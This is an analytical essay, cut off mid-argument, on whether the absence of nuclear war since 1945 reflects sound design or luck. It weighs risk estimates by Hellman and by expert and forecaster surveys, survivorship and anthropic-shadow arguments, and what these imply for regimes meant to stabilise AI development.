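# What nuclear survival can and cannot tell us about plans to stabilise AI

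## The question and the concepts it needs

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine states now hold more than 12,000 warheads, according to a contributor to Responsible Statecraft's *Symposium* (2025). Historians, strategists and former officials disagree about why those weapons have stayed unused. Their disagreement now matters to people who design *AI stabilisation regimes*, which are arrangements meant to keep states or companies from building or using artificial intelligence (AI) in ways that risk catastrophe. Some of these designers see the nuclear record as grounds for confidence, while others see it as a warning.

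Two former US secretaries of defense have read the nuclear record very differently. James Schlesinger, who served under Presidents Nixon and Ford, told the Wall Street Journal that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity" (Kirkpatrick 2009, *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World*). Deterrence here means threatening retaliation so that an adversary does not attack. Schlesinger thought the likelihood of a nuclear exchange had "substantially gone away" and that abolition would make matters worse. In a disarmed world, he argued, several states would keep the ability to rebuild weapons quickly and use it to intimidate others, and some would probably hide small stockpiles.

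Robert McNamara was US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In Errol Morris's 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, he said, "It was luck that prevented nuclear war." He drew the general lesson that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".

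In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) interprets Schlesinger as finding the risk acceptable and McNamara as finding it unacceptable. That is fair, but whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternative as well as on the size of the risk. Schlesinger could have accepted a fairly high risk because he expected a disarmed world to be even more dangerous. His phrase "gone away" also implies that the risk had once been larger. The two men may therefore have disagreed more about what should follow 1962 than about 1962 itself.

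### Two verdicts on one scale

The *design verdict* is the view that nuclear war did not happen because deterrence, norms or institutions kept its probability low. The *luck verdict* is the view that nuclear war had a substantial probability and we were lucky to avoid it. Both are claims about how probable war was beforehand. The outcome alone cannot settle them, just as a drunk driver getting home safely does not show that the trip was safe.

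In this literature, "luck" can also mean a kind of cause, something outside anyone's control that averts a catastrophe, such as a technical failure or a breach of protocol. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that policy and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck while scholars have failed to account for it. Pelopidas also led a research project that looked for past incidents of such luck, which the European Commission's research service describes in CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*. These incidents bear on the luck verdict but do not establish it, because an officer's disobedience may stop a launch that three other safeguards would have stopped anyway.

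As claims about probability, the verdicts are the ends of a scale, and most writers fall between them. Donald Rumsfeld, another defense secretary, is near the design end. Hatfield's *Luck in war* quotes him as saying that the Cold War "wasn't won through fate or luck", though the quotation fits only loosely because winning the Cold War and avoiding nuclear war are different outcomes. John Allen Gay, in the Responsible Statecraft symposium, holds that deterrence has worked so far and that the odds of war are presumably small but above zero. Arms Control Wonk (2019) calls deterrence, diplomacy and arms control essential but insufficient as explanations, because they do not fully account for restraint during the worst periods of tension. Pelopidas credits luck alongside deterrence. Herzog's *Getting Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) is nearer the luck end, saying that humanity has often escaped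 catastrophe "more by luck than design".

People who lived through the same event can place its risk at very different points on this scale. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* collects estimates from participants in the Cuban missile crisis. Douglas Dillon, who sat on President Kennedy's advisory committee, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, put it at one in 100. Kennedy himself put the odds of war between one in three and even, thirty to fifty times Bundy's figure. None of them knew during the crisis that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, which is a reason to revise all three estimates upward.

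### Three questions inside one sentence

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the United States and the Soviet Union evaded nuclear catastrophe through dialogue, and that the United States and China can avert the worst outcomes from AI in the same way. The argument is natural, and it answers three separate questions at once:

- How low was the risk of nuclear war?
- What kept it low?
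- Would that cause work for AI?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Someone could be certain that the risk was tiny and still not know why. In the symposium, Dan McCarthy credits the weapons themselves, while Jake Werner credits bureaucratic oversight inside the nuclear powers and the diplomatic structures between them. Susi Snyder replies that integrated economies or the United Nations could explain the absence of great-power war just as well, and that the only evidence for deterrence is a correlation. Rajan Menon doubts that any answer to the question of deterrence or luck rests on hard facts.

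Even if we knew what kept the nuclear peace, we would still need to know its *carry-over*, meaning how far it would also work in an AI regime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how a real cause could fail to carry over. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits is reasonably safe as long as it can strike back after an attack, and the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain from striking first to be tempted. The paper then models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, in which the winner dominates the loser in every domain. The loser cannot threaten to strike back, so waiting provides no safety. If that model is right, we could infer little about an AGI race even from perfect evidence that retaliation kept the nuclear peace.

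Other authors are more confident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls the maturity of nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. In their own article, Klyman and Piliero expect dialogue to carry over but doubt that controls on the spread of the technology will, because AI has no firm line between civil and military use, anyone can copy a released model, and private firms build most of the systems (51 notable models in 2023, against two from governments). A planner therefore needs to judge separately whether each cause of nuclear survival would carry over to AI, and cannot settle this by asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons.

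### Compounding

The *yearly risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, or a regime fails, in a given year. Hellman refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a time period, because the phrase is meaningless without one.

If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of getting through *n* years is

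(1 − *p*)^*n*

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which makes it 71 years old in 2026. If the risk of deterrence failing were 1% each year, the chance of no failure in 71 years would be 0.99^71, or about 49%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10 years | 71 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.06% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 49% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 37% |
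| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 90% |

At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving to the present was about 50%, so the absence of a war is consistent with Hellman's belief in a risk of that size. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the last 71 years was 93%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is only 37%. A person could accept the design verdict about the last 71 years and still agree with McNamara about the future, because his claim depends on the word "indefinite". Schlesinger's "perpetuity" also has no end date, and any constant yearly risk above zero eventually ends in failure.

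The formula assumes the same risk every year, but past risk varied. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk in the first 66 years of deterrence, but only 0.13% of the time. When risk varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that one year carried a 50% risk and the other seventy carried 0.3% each. The average is still 1% a year, but the chance of surviving all 71 years is about 41%, compared with 49% under a constant 1% risk. Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can say when the next such crisis will come.

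### Bayes' rule in odds form

Compounding starts from a risk and gives the chance of a record. Bayes' rule runs the other way, from a record to a belief about the risk. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.

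Suppose an invented arrangement is either sturdy, with a 1% risk of failure each year, or fragile, with a 10% risk, and ten years pass without a failure. In the table, that record has a probability of 90% if the arrangement is sturdy and 35% if it is fragile, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.6 in favour of sturdy. An observer who began at even odds should now put the odds of sturdy at 2.6 to 1, a probability of about 72%. Another, who began at 1 to 9 against sturdy, should now put them at about 0.29 to 1, or 22%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same ten years and still disagree, which is one way Schlesinger and McNamara could reach different conclusions from the same history. One year without a failure would have changed the observers' estimates much less, since the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1 (99% divided by 90%).

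How close a year came to nuclear war can be evidence, as well as whether war occurred. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss, with tails meaning no war. He argues that if every coin had dropped straight onto tails, that would favour Schlesinger, while a coin that teetered on its edge before falling would favour McNamara. He counts 1962 as a year when the coin teetered. By Bayes' rule, a teetering coin supports McNamara only to the extent that teetering is more probable when the risk is high than when it is low, regardless of how frightening the episode felt.

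### Why planners of AI regimes turn to nuclear history

AI stabilisation regimes come in several forms. One is deterrence by sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for rivals to disable a state's bid for AI dominance. Another is a treaty with inspections, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civil nuclear programmes. A third is an agreed slowdown, in which states or companies promise to hold back more powerful systems for a time.

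The most systematic account of how scholars connect such plans to nuclear history is Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- *Early development and governance.* These works study the years around the first bomb, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.
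- *International security and strategy.* Here authors adapt deterrence theory, model technology races, and compare control of advanced chips with control of bomb-grade material.
- *International institutions and agreements.* The IAEA and the arms control treaties are the usual models, and verification is the usual difficulty.
- *Domestic safety regulation.* This newer group borrows from the licensing, liability and incident-reporting rules of the nuclear power industry.

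The last group draws on the regulation of reactors, so the argument over why no nuclear war occurred has little bearing on it. For the other areas, Hatz finds that authors justify the comparison by pointing to the scale of the possible harm, the civil and military uses of both technologies, and their strategic importance. Hatz also reports these authors' doubts, including that history offers only one case and cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

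Hatz's central finding is that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition, offers warnings about what fails, and makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss. These uses do not depend on the design verdict either. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it saw as a bid to lock in American dominance, and that is a useful warning whether the following decades were safe or lucky. The verdict matters when a planner argues that an AI regime will be safe *because* its nuclear counterpart was. The 43 works Hatz reviewed cannot show how common that argument is among scholars in general, since Hatz included only writing that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI.

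### Holding arrangements and lasting exits

A *holding arrangement* is a regime that contains a danger only while people maintain it. A *lasting exit* is a state in which the danger no longer needs continuous management. Nuclear deterrence has been a holding arrangement for its whole history.

Its own defenders describe it that way. Schlesinger told Kirkpatrick that the United States uses its nuclear weapons every day, to deter enemies and reassure allies, and he worried about ageing warheads and the retirement of the people who knew how to make them. The non-proliferation regime, the set of agreements that limits the number of nuclear states, also needs upkeep. The political scientist Graham Allison, in Global Neighbours' *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, calls it fragile, in constant need of maintenance and now at risk of unravelling. Great Decisions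 (2026), a foreign-policy briefing book, describes it as voluntary self-restriction that countries maintain because it makes them feel safer. New technology can also weaken the nuclear balance even if nobody has chosen to abandon it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work could make missiles and submarines much easier to find, and so undermine the threat of retaliation.

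Abolition is the obvious candidate for a nuclear exit, and several contributors to the symposium think nothing else would provide real safety. If Schlesinger's objection is right, abolition would be another holding arrangement, because people would still know how to build the weapons and someone would have to watch for cheating indefinitely.

Holding arrangements and lasting exits differ in how their yearly risks compound. Under a holding arrangement, the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, so the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time, even if the risk is only 1% a year. Under a lasting exit, the yearly risk falls fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stays bounded. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 90%.

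A holding arrangement can still be worth having if an exit is foreseeable. An AI regime with a 1% yearly risk of failure has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years, which might be long enough for researchers to make advanced systems safe without the regime. Seventy-one years of nuclear deterrence are evidence about how long one arrangement could hold, but they include no example of moving from holding to exit. A planner who relies on that move for AI has to argue for it on other grounds.

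## Estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war

Researchers cannot estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war by counting past nuclear wars, because none has occurred since deterrence began. They can instead either break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened, and estimate the probability of each, or ask specialists and skilled forecasters for a number. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford known for his work in cryptography, has done the most to develop the step-by-step approach.

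### The 2008 event chain

Hellman found no published estimate of how often nuclear deterrence should be expected to fail, so he made his own in 2008. He used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers apply to reactors and spacecraft. The method splits a catastrophe into a sequence of smaller failures, so that experience with the early steps can inform an estimate even if the last step has never happened. For example, the Concorde's tyres had burst many times before a burst tyre led to a fatal crash.

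A full analysis would have needed a team of specialists. Hellman worked alone and considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, reported his main inputs for Stanford, and Hellman explained them at length in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). The chain has four steps:

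1. *Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba: 6% a year.* Hellman counted three such events between 1960 and 2010. They were the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.
2. *The event leads to a major crisis: 33%.* Only the missiles in Turkey did so, in 1962.
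3. *Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis: 10 to 50%.*
4. *That use grows into full-scale nuclear war: 10 to 50%.*

Multiplying the first two numbers gives a 2% chance each year of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or one every fifty years. Multiplying by the third gives a 0.2 to 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, and by the fourth, a 0.02 to 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale war. The last two results are easy to confuse, but the range for nuclear use includes a single nuclear torpedo fired at an American destroyer, even if no general war followed.

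The 6% and the 33% are based on very few historical events. Three events in fifty years are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 18% a year. Hellman also had to judge what counted as an event, since Reagan never reimposed the blockade. He wondered whether 33% was too high, because leaders might have learned from 1962, or too low, because the later events suggested that they had not. He decided that these roughly cancelled out.

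The number of initiating events does not affect the estimated rate of crises. Three events in fifty years, with one in three leading to a crisis, gives one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found ten events, the rate of events would have been 20% a year and the chance of each leading to a crisis one in ten, so the product would still have been 2%. The historical part of the chain therefore rests on there having been one Cuban missile crisis. Hellman later merged the two inputs into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

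The other two inputs are judgements. To estimate the chance of nuclear use, Hellman started with what participants in the 1962 crisis said about its danger, which supported anything from 1% to 50%. He discounted the low estimates of McGeorge Bundy and Douglas Dillon because neither man knew about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That raised the lower bound from 1% to 10%, which also raised the lower bound of the final estimate tenfold. His later account gives the range as 1% to 50%, but his published results depend on the 10% lower bound. He also concedes that the participants spoke loosely of "war", which could mean a conventional war or an all-out nuclear one. He had no comparable testimony for the step from nuclear use to full-scale war, and he reused the same range to avoid seeming alarmist.

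Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, Korea, South Asia and every other place where a war could begin. That is right only if the figures for Cuba are not too high. They may be too high because he chose Cuba for its crisis, and a place picked for its worst episode tends to look more dangerous than it is. The omissions lower the estimate while the selection tends to raise it, and the chain gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

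### Ruling out 10% and 0.1%

By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument for a first estimate. It uses a process of elimination and is meant to find the yearly risk only to the nearest power of ten.

A risk of 10% a year looks too high. Hellman calculates that the chance of surviving sixty years at that rate would be less than one in 500 (0.9^60 is about 0.0018). He adds that if McNamara was right about the role of luck, even this conclusion might need reconsidering.

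A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to Hellman, because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. There was one major crisis in the 66 years to 2021, which implies about fifteen in a thousand years. Given how dangerous that crisis was in 1962, he thinks at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war.

Ruling out 10% and 0.1% leaves Hellman with 1%, the power of ten between them. His range of 0.3% to 3% covers the values that round to 1% on a logarithmic scale, so it does not measure the error in any data. Over ten years, he has put the question informally to about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement shows that the argument is persuasive but adds little evidence about the risk.

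The case against 10% is much stronger than the case against 0.1%. If each of fifteen crises had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be 79%. If each had Bundy's 1% chance, the total would be only 14%, and a thousand years of deterrence would look survivable. The argument therefore depends on the same judgement about 1962 as the event chain.

Even if Hellman is right about 1962, crises of that kind are not enough to produce a risk of 1% a year. One crisis every 66 years, with a 10 to 50% chance of nuclear use in each, gives about 0.15 to 0.76% a year, and the bottom of that range is closer to 0.1% than to 1%. To reach 1%, either each crisis would need a two-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, or lesser crises and accidents would have to add a good deal of risk. Hellman thinks they do, and lists the wars in Georgia and Ukraine among the events that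 a fuller model should include, but he has not estimated their share. His argument makes a reasonable case for a risk above 0.1% and a weaker one for a risk of about 1%.

Graves's *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* counts crises differently but reaches a similar estimate. It counts two, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimates an 11% chance of nuclear war over forty years, or about 0.3% a year. The inputs in its abstract seem to imply a higher risk. If a crisis occurs every 57 years on average and has an average chance of about 44% of triggering a war, the risk would be roughly 27% over forty years, or 0.8% a year.

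### How much of the risk fell in 1962

Both of Hellman's methods produce one constant rate, even though he thinks a single month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. An average like this can still be useful for planning, just as a city can use its average yearly earthquake risk even though nearly all the damage will happen on a few days.

His remark about the worst month is consistent with his estimate of 1% a year. At that rate, the yearly risks over 66 years add up to 66 percentage points, and a tenth of that would give the month at least a 6 or 7% chance of war. Multiplying the probabilities of the last two steps in his event chain gives a 1 to 25% chance of full-scale war in such a crisis, which is compatible with that figure.

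Anyone's estimate for 1962 also sets a minimum for the average risk over the whole period. Suppose that the other seventy years since 1955 had carried no risk at all. The average yearly risk that gives the same overall chance of survival would then be:

| Chance of war in 1962 | Whose estimate | Minimum average yearly risk, 1955–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Bundy | 0.014% |
| 10% | Hellman's lower figure for nuclear use | 0.15% |
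| 33% | Kennedy's lower figure | 0.57% |
| 50% | Kennedy's upper figure | 0.97% |

Anyone who puts the average at 0.1% a year must therefore believe that the Cuban crisis had less than a 7% chance of ending in nuclear war, and less still if any other year was dangerous. Kennedy's estimate is above that limit, if he meant nuclear war, while Bundy's is well below it.

The future risk may differ from the past average. Leaders may have learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as Schlesinger's remark that the danger had "substantially gone away" suggests, or the growing number of nuclear states may have raised the risk. Hellman's constant rate assumes that future crises will be about as frequent and as dangerous as past ones.

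### What experts and forecasters expect

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of nuclear specialists on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with the Open Nuclear Network. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

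The researchers' main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They also asked 401 members of the US public this question. The interquartile range in the table contains the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Median | Interquartile range | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
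| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

Inverting the compounding formula converts a probability *P* over about 21 years into a constant yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/21). The middle half of the experts' estimates then ranges from about 0.05% to 1% a year. Hellman's 1% is at the top of that range and about twenty times the superforecasters' median.

The gap is wider than it appears from those numbers, because Hellman was estimating the risk of a rarer event, a full-scale war that he expects would kill over a billion people. A war between India and Pakistan could pass the survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. Hellman's older estimate, based on a chain of events, fits the survey better. Its range for full-scale war, 0.02 to 0.5% a year, includes both medians.

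It is hard to say whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within months, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of accuracy over decades. As a partial check, the researchers asked everyone to predict the experts' median forecast, and superforecasters did this better than the experts themselves. The third of experts who did worst gave a median forecast of catastrophe of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. The highest forecasts may therefore have come from people who misjudged their field, although predicting colleagues' views is a different skill from predicting war. However, when the task was to predict experts' answers about specific events before 2030, the more accurate experts tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

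Few of the survey's participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, so it provides little evidence of how people in Russia, China or the Koreas see the danger. Most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks, and few came from governments or the military.

The researchers also asked participants which of three statements about deterrence came closest to their view, and the experts divided almost evenly:

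| View of nuclear deterrence | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently fragile, because irrationality or chance can break it | 33% | 24% |
| Can be robust, given clear communication, tight control and mutual assured destruction | 36% | 44% |
| Could be effective, but is not safe at present | 31% | 32% |

Experts who called deterrence fragile gave somewhat higher forecasts of catastrophe, while superforecasters who did so gave somewhat lower ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in this sample people's views on deterrence predicted little about how much risk they saw.

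Many participants with low forecasts pointed out in their written explanations that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so their forecasts already reflect the survival record. A reader who started from the superforecasters' 1% and used Bayes' rule to lower it because we have survived this long would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Earlier surveys and later events

Williams and colleagues tabulate four earlier surveys, with yearly rates:

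| Survey | Event | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997, 23 non-experts | The same | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005, 79 security experts (Lugar Survey) | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts (Project for Study of the 21st Century) | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
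| 2022, 12 experts (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament) | Nuclear weapons reduce humanity by at least a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters (same tournament) | The same | 4% | 0.05% |

The 2015 entry is uncertain because elsewhere in their report the researchers give the result as 5% over 25 years, or about 0.2% a year.

The rates range from 0.05% to 2.2%, but much of that spread arises because the estimates cover different events. A single terrorist bomb would have counted as a nuclear attack in the 2005 estimate, while the 2022 question required the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Forecasters also disagree about the same event. Experts gave twice the superforecasters' figure for 2100 in the 2022 tournament, and five times their figure in the 2024 survey.

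Only one of these forecasts has been tested. The median respondent to the Lugar Survey gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and that period ended in 2015 without one. This hardly counts against the forecast, and it fits an estimate of 2% only slightly better.

The 2024 survey closed in August, before India and Pakistan fought in 2025. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes that conflict as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The median expert in the survey had given a 20% chance of a conflict between the two countries with more than 500 deaths in a year before 2030, and thought such a conflict would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 40%. The median superforecaster thought it would not change the risk.

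Bunn also cites a 2022 estimate by US agencies of a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. This estimate cannot be compared directly with the yearly rates above, because it depended on Crimea being threatened and covered any nuclear use. But the odds were as high as those Kennedy gave sixty years earlier. If the agencies were right, crises with a large chance of nuclear use did not end with the Cold War.

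### What six policies might change

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how much six policies would reduce the risk. They told participants to count only the effects of a policy itself and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

| Policy | Reduction in risk, median expert | Reduction, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
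| Secure crisis communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its systems could cause accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint risk assessment for AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
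| US president loses sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked |

About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would increase the risk, by slowing an American response or making the deterrent less credible. Williams and colleagues accept that their list of policies leans towards restraint, and that some experts would rather reduce the risk by strengthening arsenals.

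The experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of five about the risk, but gave similar answers about what fraction of it the six policies together would remove. Their estimates of the absolute reduction therefore differed widely, with a median of 2 percentage points among experts and 0.3 among superforecasters. It seems easier to agree on whether a measure would help than on how large the risk is.

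### Whether a rough number is worth having

That pattern fits the advice of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that comparing the relative risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating absolute risk. The committee gives several reasons for caution about absolute figures. There is very little direct evidence, and the many possible paths to war involve factors that depend on one another. Expert opinion is often the only source for some of the inputs, and experts have biases. Analysts must also make assumptions about what adversaries can do and intend to do, and those assumptions can affect the answer. Scouras, in *Reflections*, similarly finds that historical case studies, expert judgement, risk assessment and complex systems theory each contribute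 something, but none is a "silver bullet".

Hellman accepts most of this and replies that even a very crude estimate can be enough to make a decision. If the chance of deterrence failing were one in 100 million a year, about the same as that of an extinction-level asteroid strike, the risk would be acceptable. At 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. These figures differ by a factor of a million, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is still good enough to distinguish them. The level of risk also affects which reforms make sense, since a change that would be reckless at 0.0001% a year could be well worth trying at 1%.

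Hellman makes the stronger case on whether the risk is too high. He notes that engineers design a modern nuclear power plant to have less than a 0.0001% chance of catastrophic failure a year. The superforecasters' median estimate for nuclear war, among the lowest here, is about 500 times that. Even someone who rejects Hellman's 1% estimate could therefore conclude that the world tolerates far more risk from nuclear weapons than from reactors.

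A rough order of magnitude is less useful for choosing between the design and luck verdicts. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% a year, the chance of getting through 71 years without a catastrophe would be about 97%, so survival would have been expected. At Hellman's 1%, it would be 49%. Serious estimates therefore support both verdicts, and relative risks cannot settle the question because the answer depends on the absolute level of risk.

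### A worked example: 0.1% against 2%

The survival record can still shift the odds between the two verdicts, and a simple example shows by how much. Let "design" mean a yearly risk of 0.1% and "luck" a yearly risk of 2%. Hellman considers the lower figure too low, and it is close to the rate implied by the 12 experts of 2022. The higher figure is in the upper part of Hellman's range. Both figures are illustrative, and the example omits the many plausible rates between them to keep the arithmetic short.

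The chances of no nuclear war in the 71 years from 1955 to 2026 are:

- under design, 0.999^71, or about 0.93
- under luck, 0.98^71, or about 0.24

The likelihood ratio is 0.93 divided by 0.24, or about 3.9. Someone who began with equal odds should now favour design by about 3.9 to 1, a probability of about 80%, while someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of luck should now consider the two almost equally likely. The starting odds have to leave out the survival record, or it would count twice.

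The result depends heavily on the yearly risk of war assumed under the luck hypothesis. If that risk were 1%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9, and equal starting odds would give design a probability of about 66%. The calculation also considers only the absence of a war, so it ignores how close some years came to one. It treats our being here to look back as ordinary evidence.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that design has prevented nuclear war, which would put the yearly risk at 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it was luck, which would put the risk at 2%. The risk to plan for in the coming year is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 0.5%, well above 0.1%. More than four-fifths of that 0.5% comes from the 20% chance that it was luck.

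## Whether survivorship spoils the evidence

The odds of 3.9 to 1 in favour of design come from treating 71 years without a nuclear war like a run of coin tosses. But a large enough war would have killed the people who might have recorded it, so perhaps anyone who looks back will find a past without one, however dangerous that past was. Planners of AI regimes face a different problem, because the models that come to mind are mostly arrangements that lasted. Both may be examples of *survivorship bias*, the error of treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all cases, though in the second the planners do the filtering themselves.

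### The anthropic shadow

The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural hazards, argued that it makes historical records understate the most destructive risks. For example, if a 100-kilometre object had struck the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. The absence of such a crater therefore does not show that such objects are rare.

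Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P* and which humanity survives with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that includes the catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the share is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or one in eleven. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate drawn from history would be too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, they say, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

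Ćirković and colleagues use this to attack the well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same worry about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), and tried to avoid it by using the ages of planets. Ćirković and colleagues count global nuclear war among the threats to human existence but do not apply their formula to it. If their reasoning does apply to nuclear war, surviving the Cold War gives no support to the design verdict.

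### Why the effects cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas argues that we should base our beliefs on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

The argument uses a model in which a supervolcano erupts before each generation of people with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with a known probability *Q*. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, finds that eruptions came before some fraction of the generations so far and that life survived them all. Thomas holds that Jack should expect *P* to be close to that fraction, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should expect the chance of heads to be close to the observed frequency.

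The shadow seems convincing because Jack resembles Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, so she learns almost nothing about small ones. Thomas then supposes Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The big holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, although she still could not have caught one. Jack's equivalent of the big holes is the existence of his generation, which would be improbable if fatal eruptions were common and is therefore evidence about *P*.

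A second pair of cases concerns a Mediterranean diet. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow it and notes that none has died of a heart attack. He has learned almost nothing, because he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The two cases differ only in how David chose the people.

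Thomas sums up the volcano case in three claims about events that could end all life:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the historical frequency is evidence for a true rate above the observed one.
- (C) These effects cancel, so the record supports a true rate close to the observed one.

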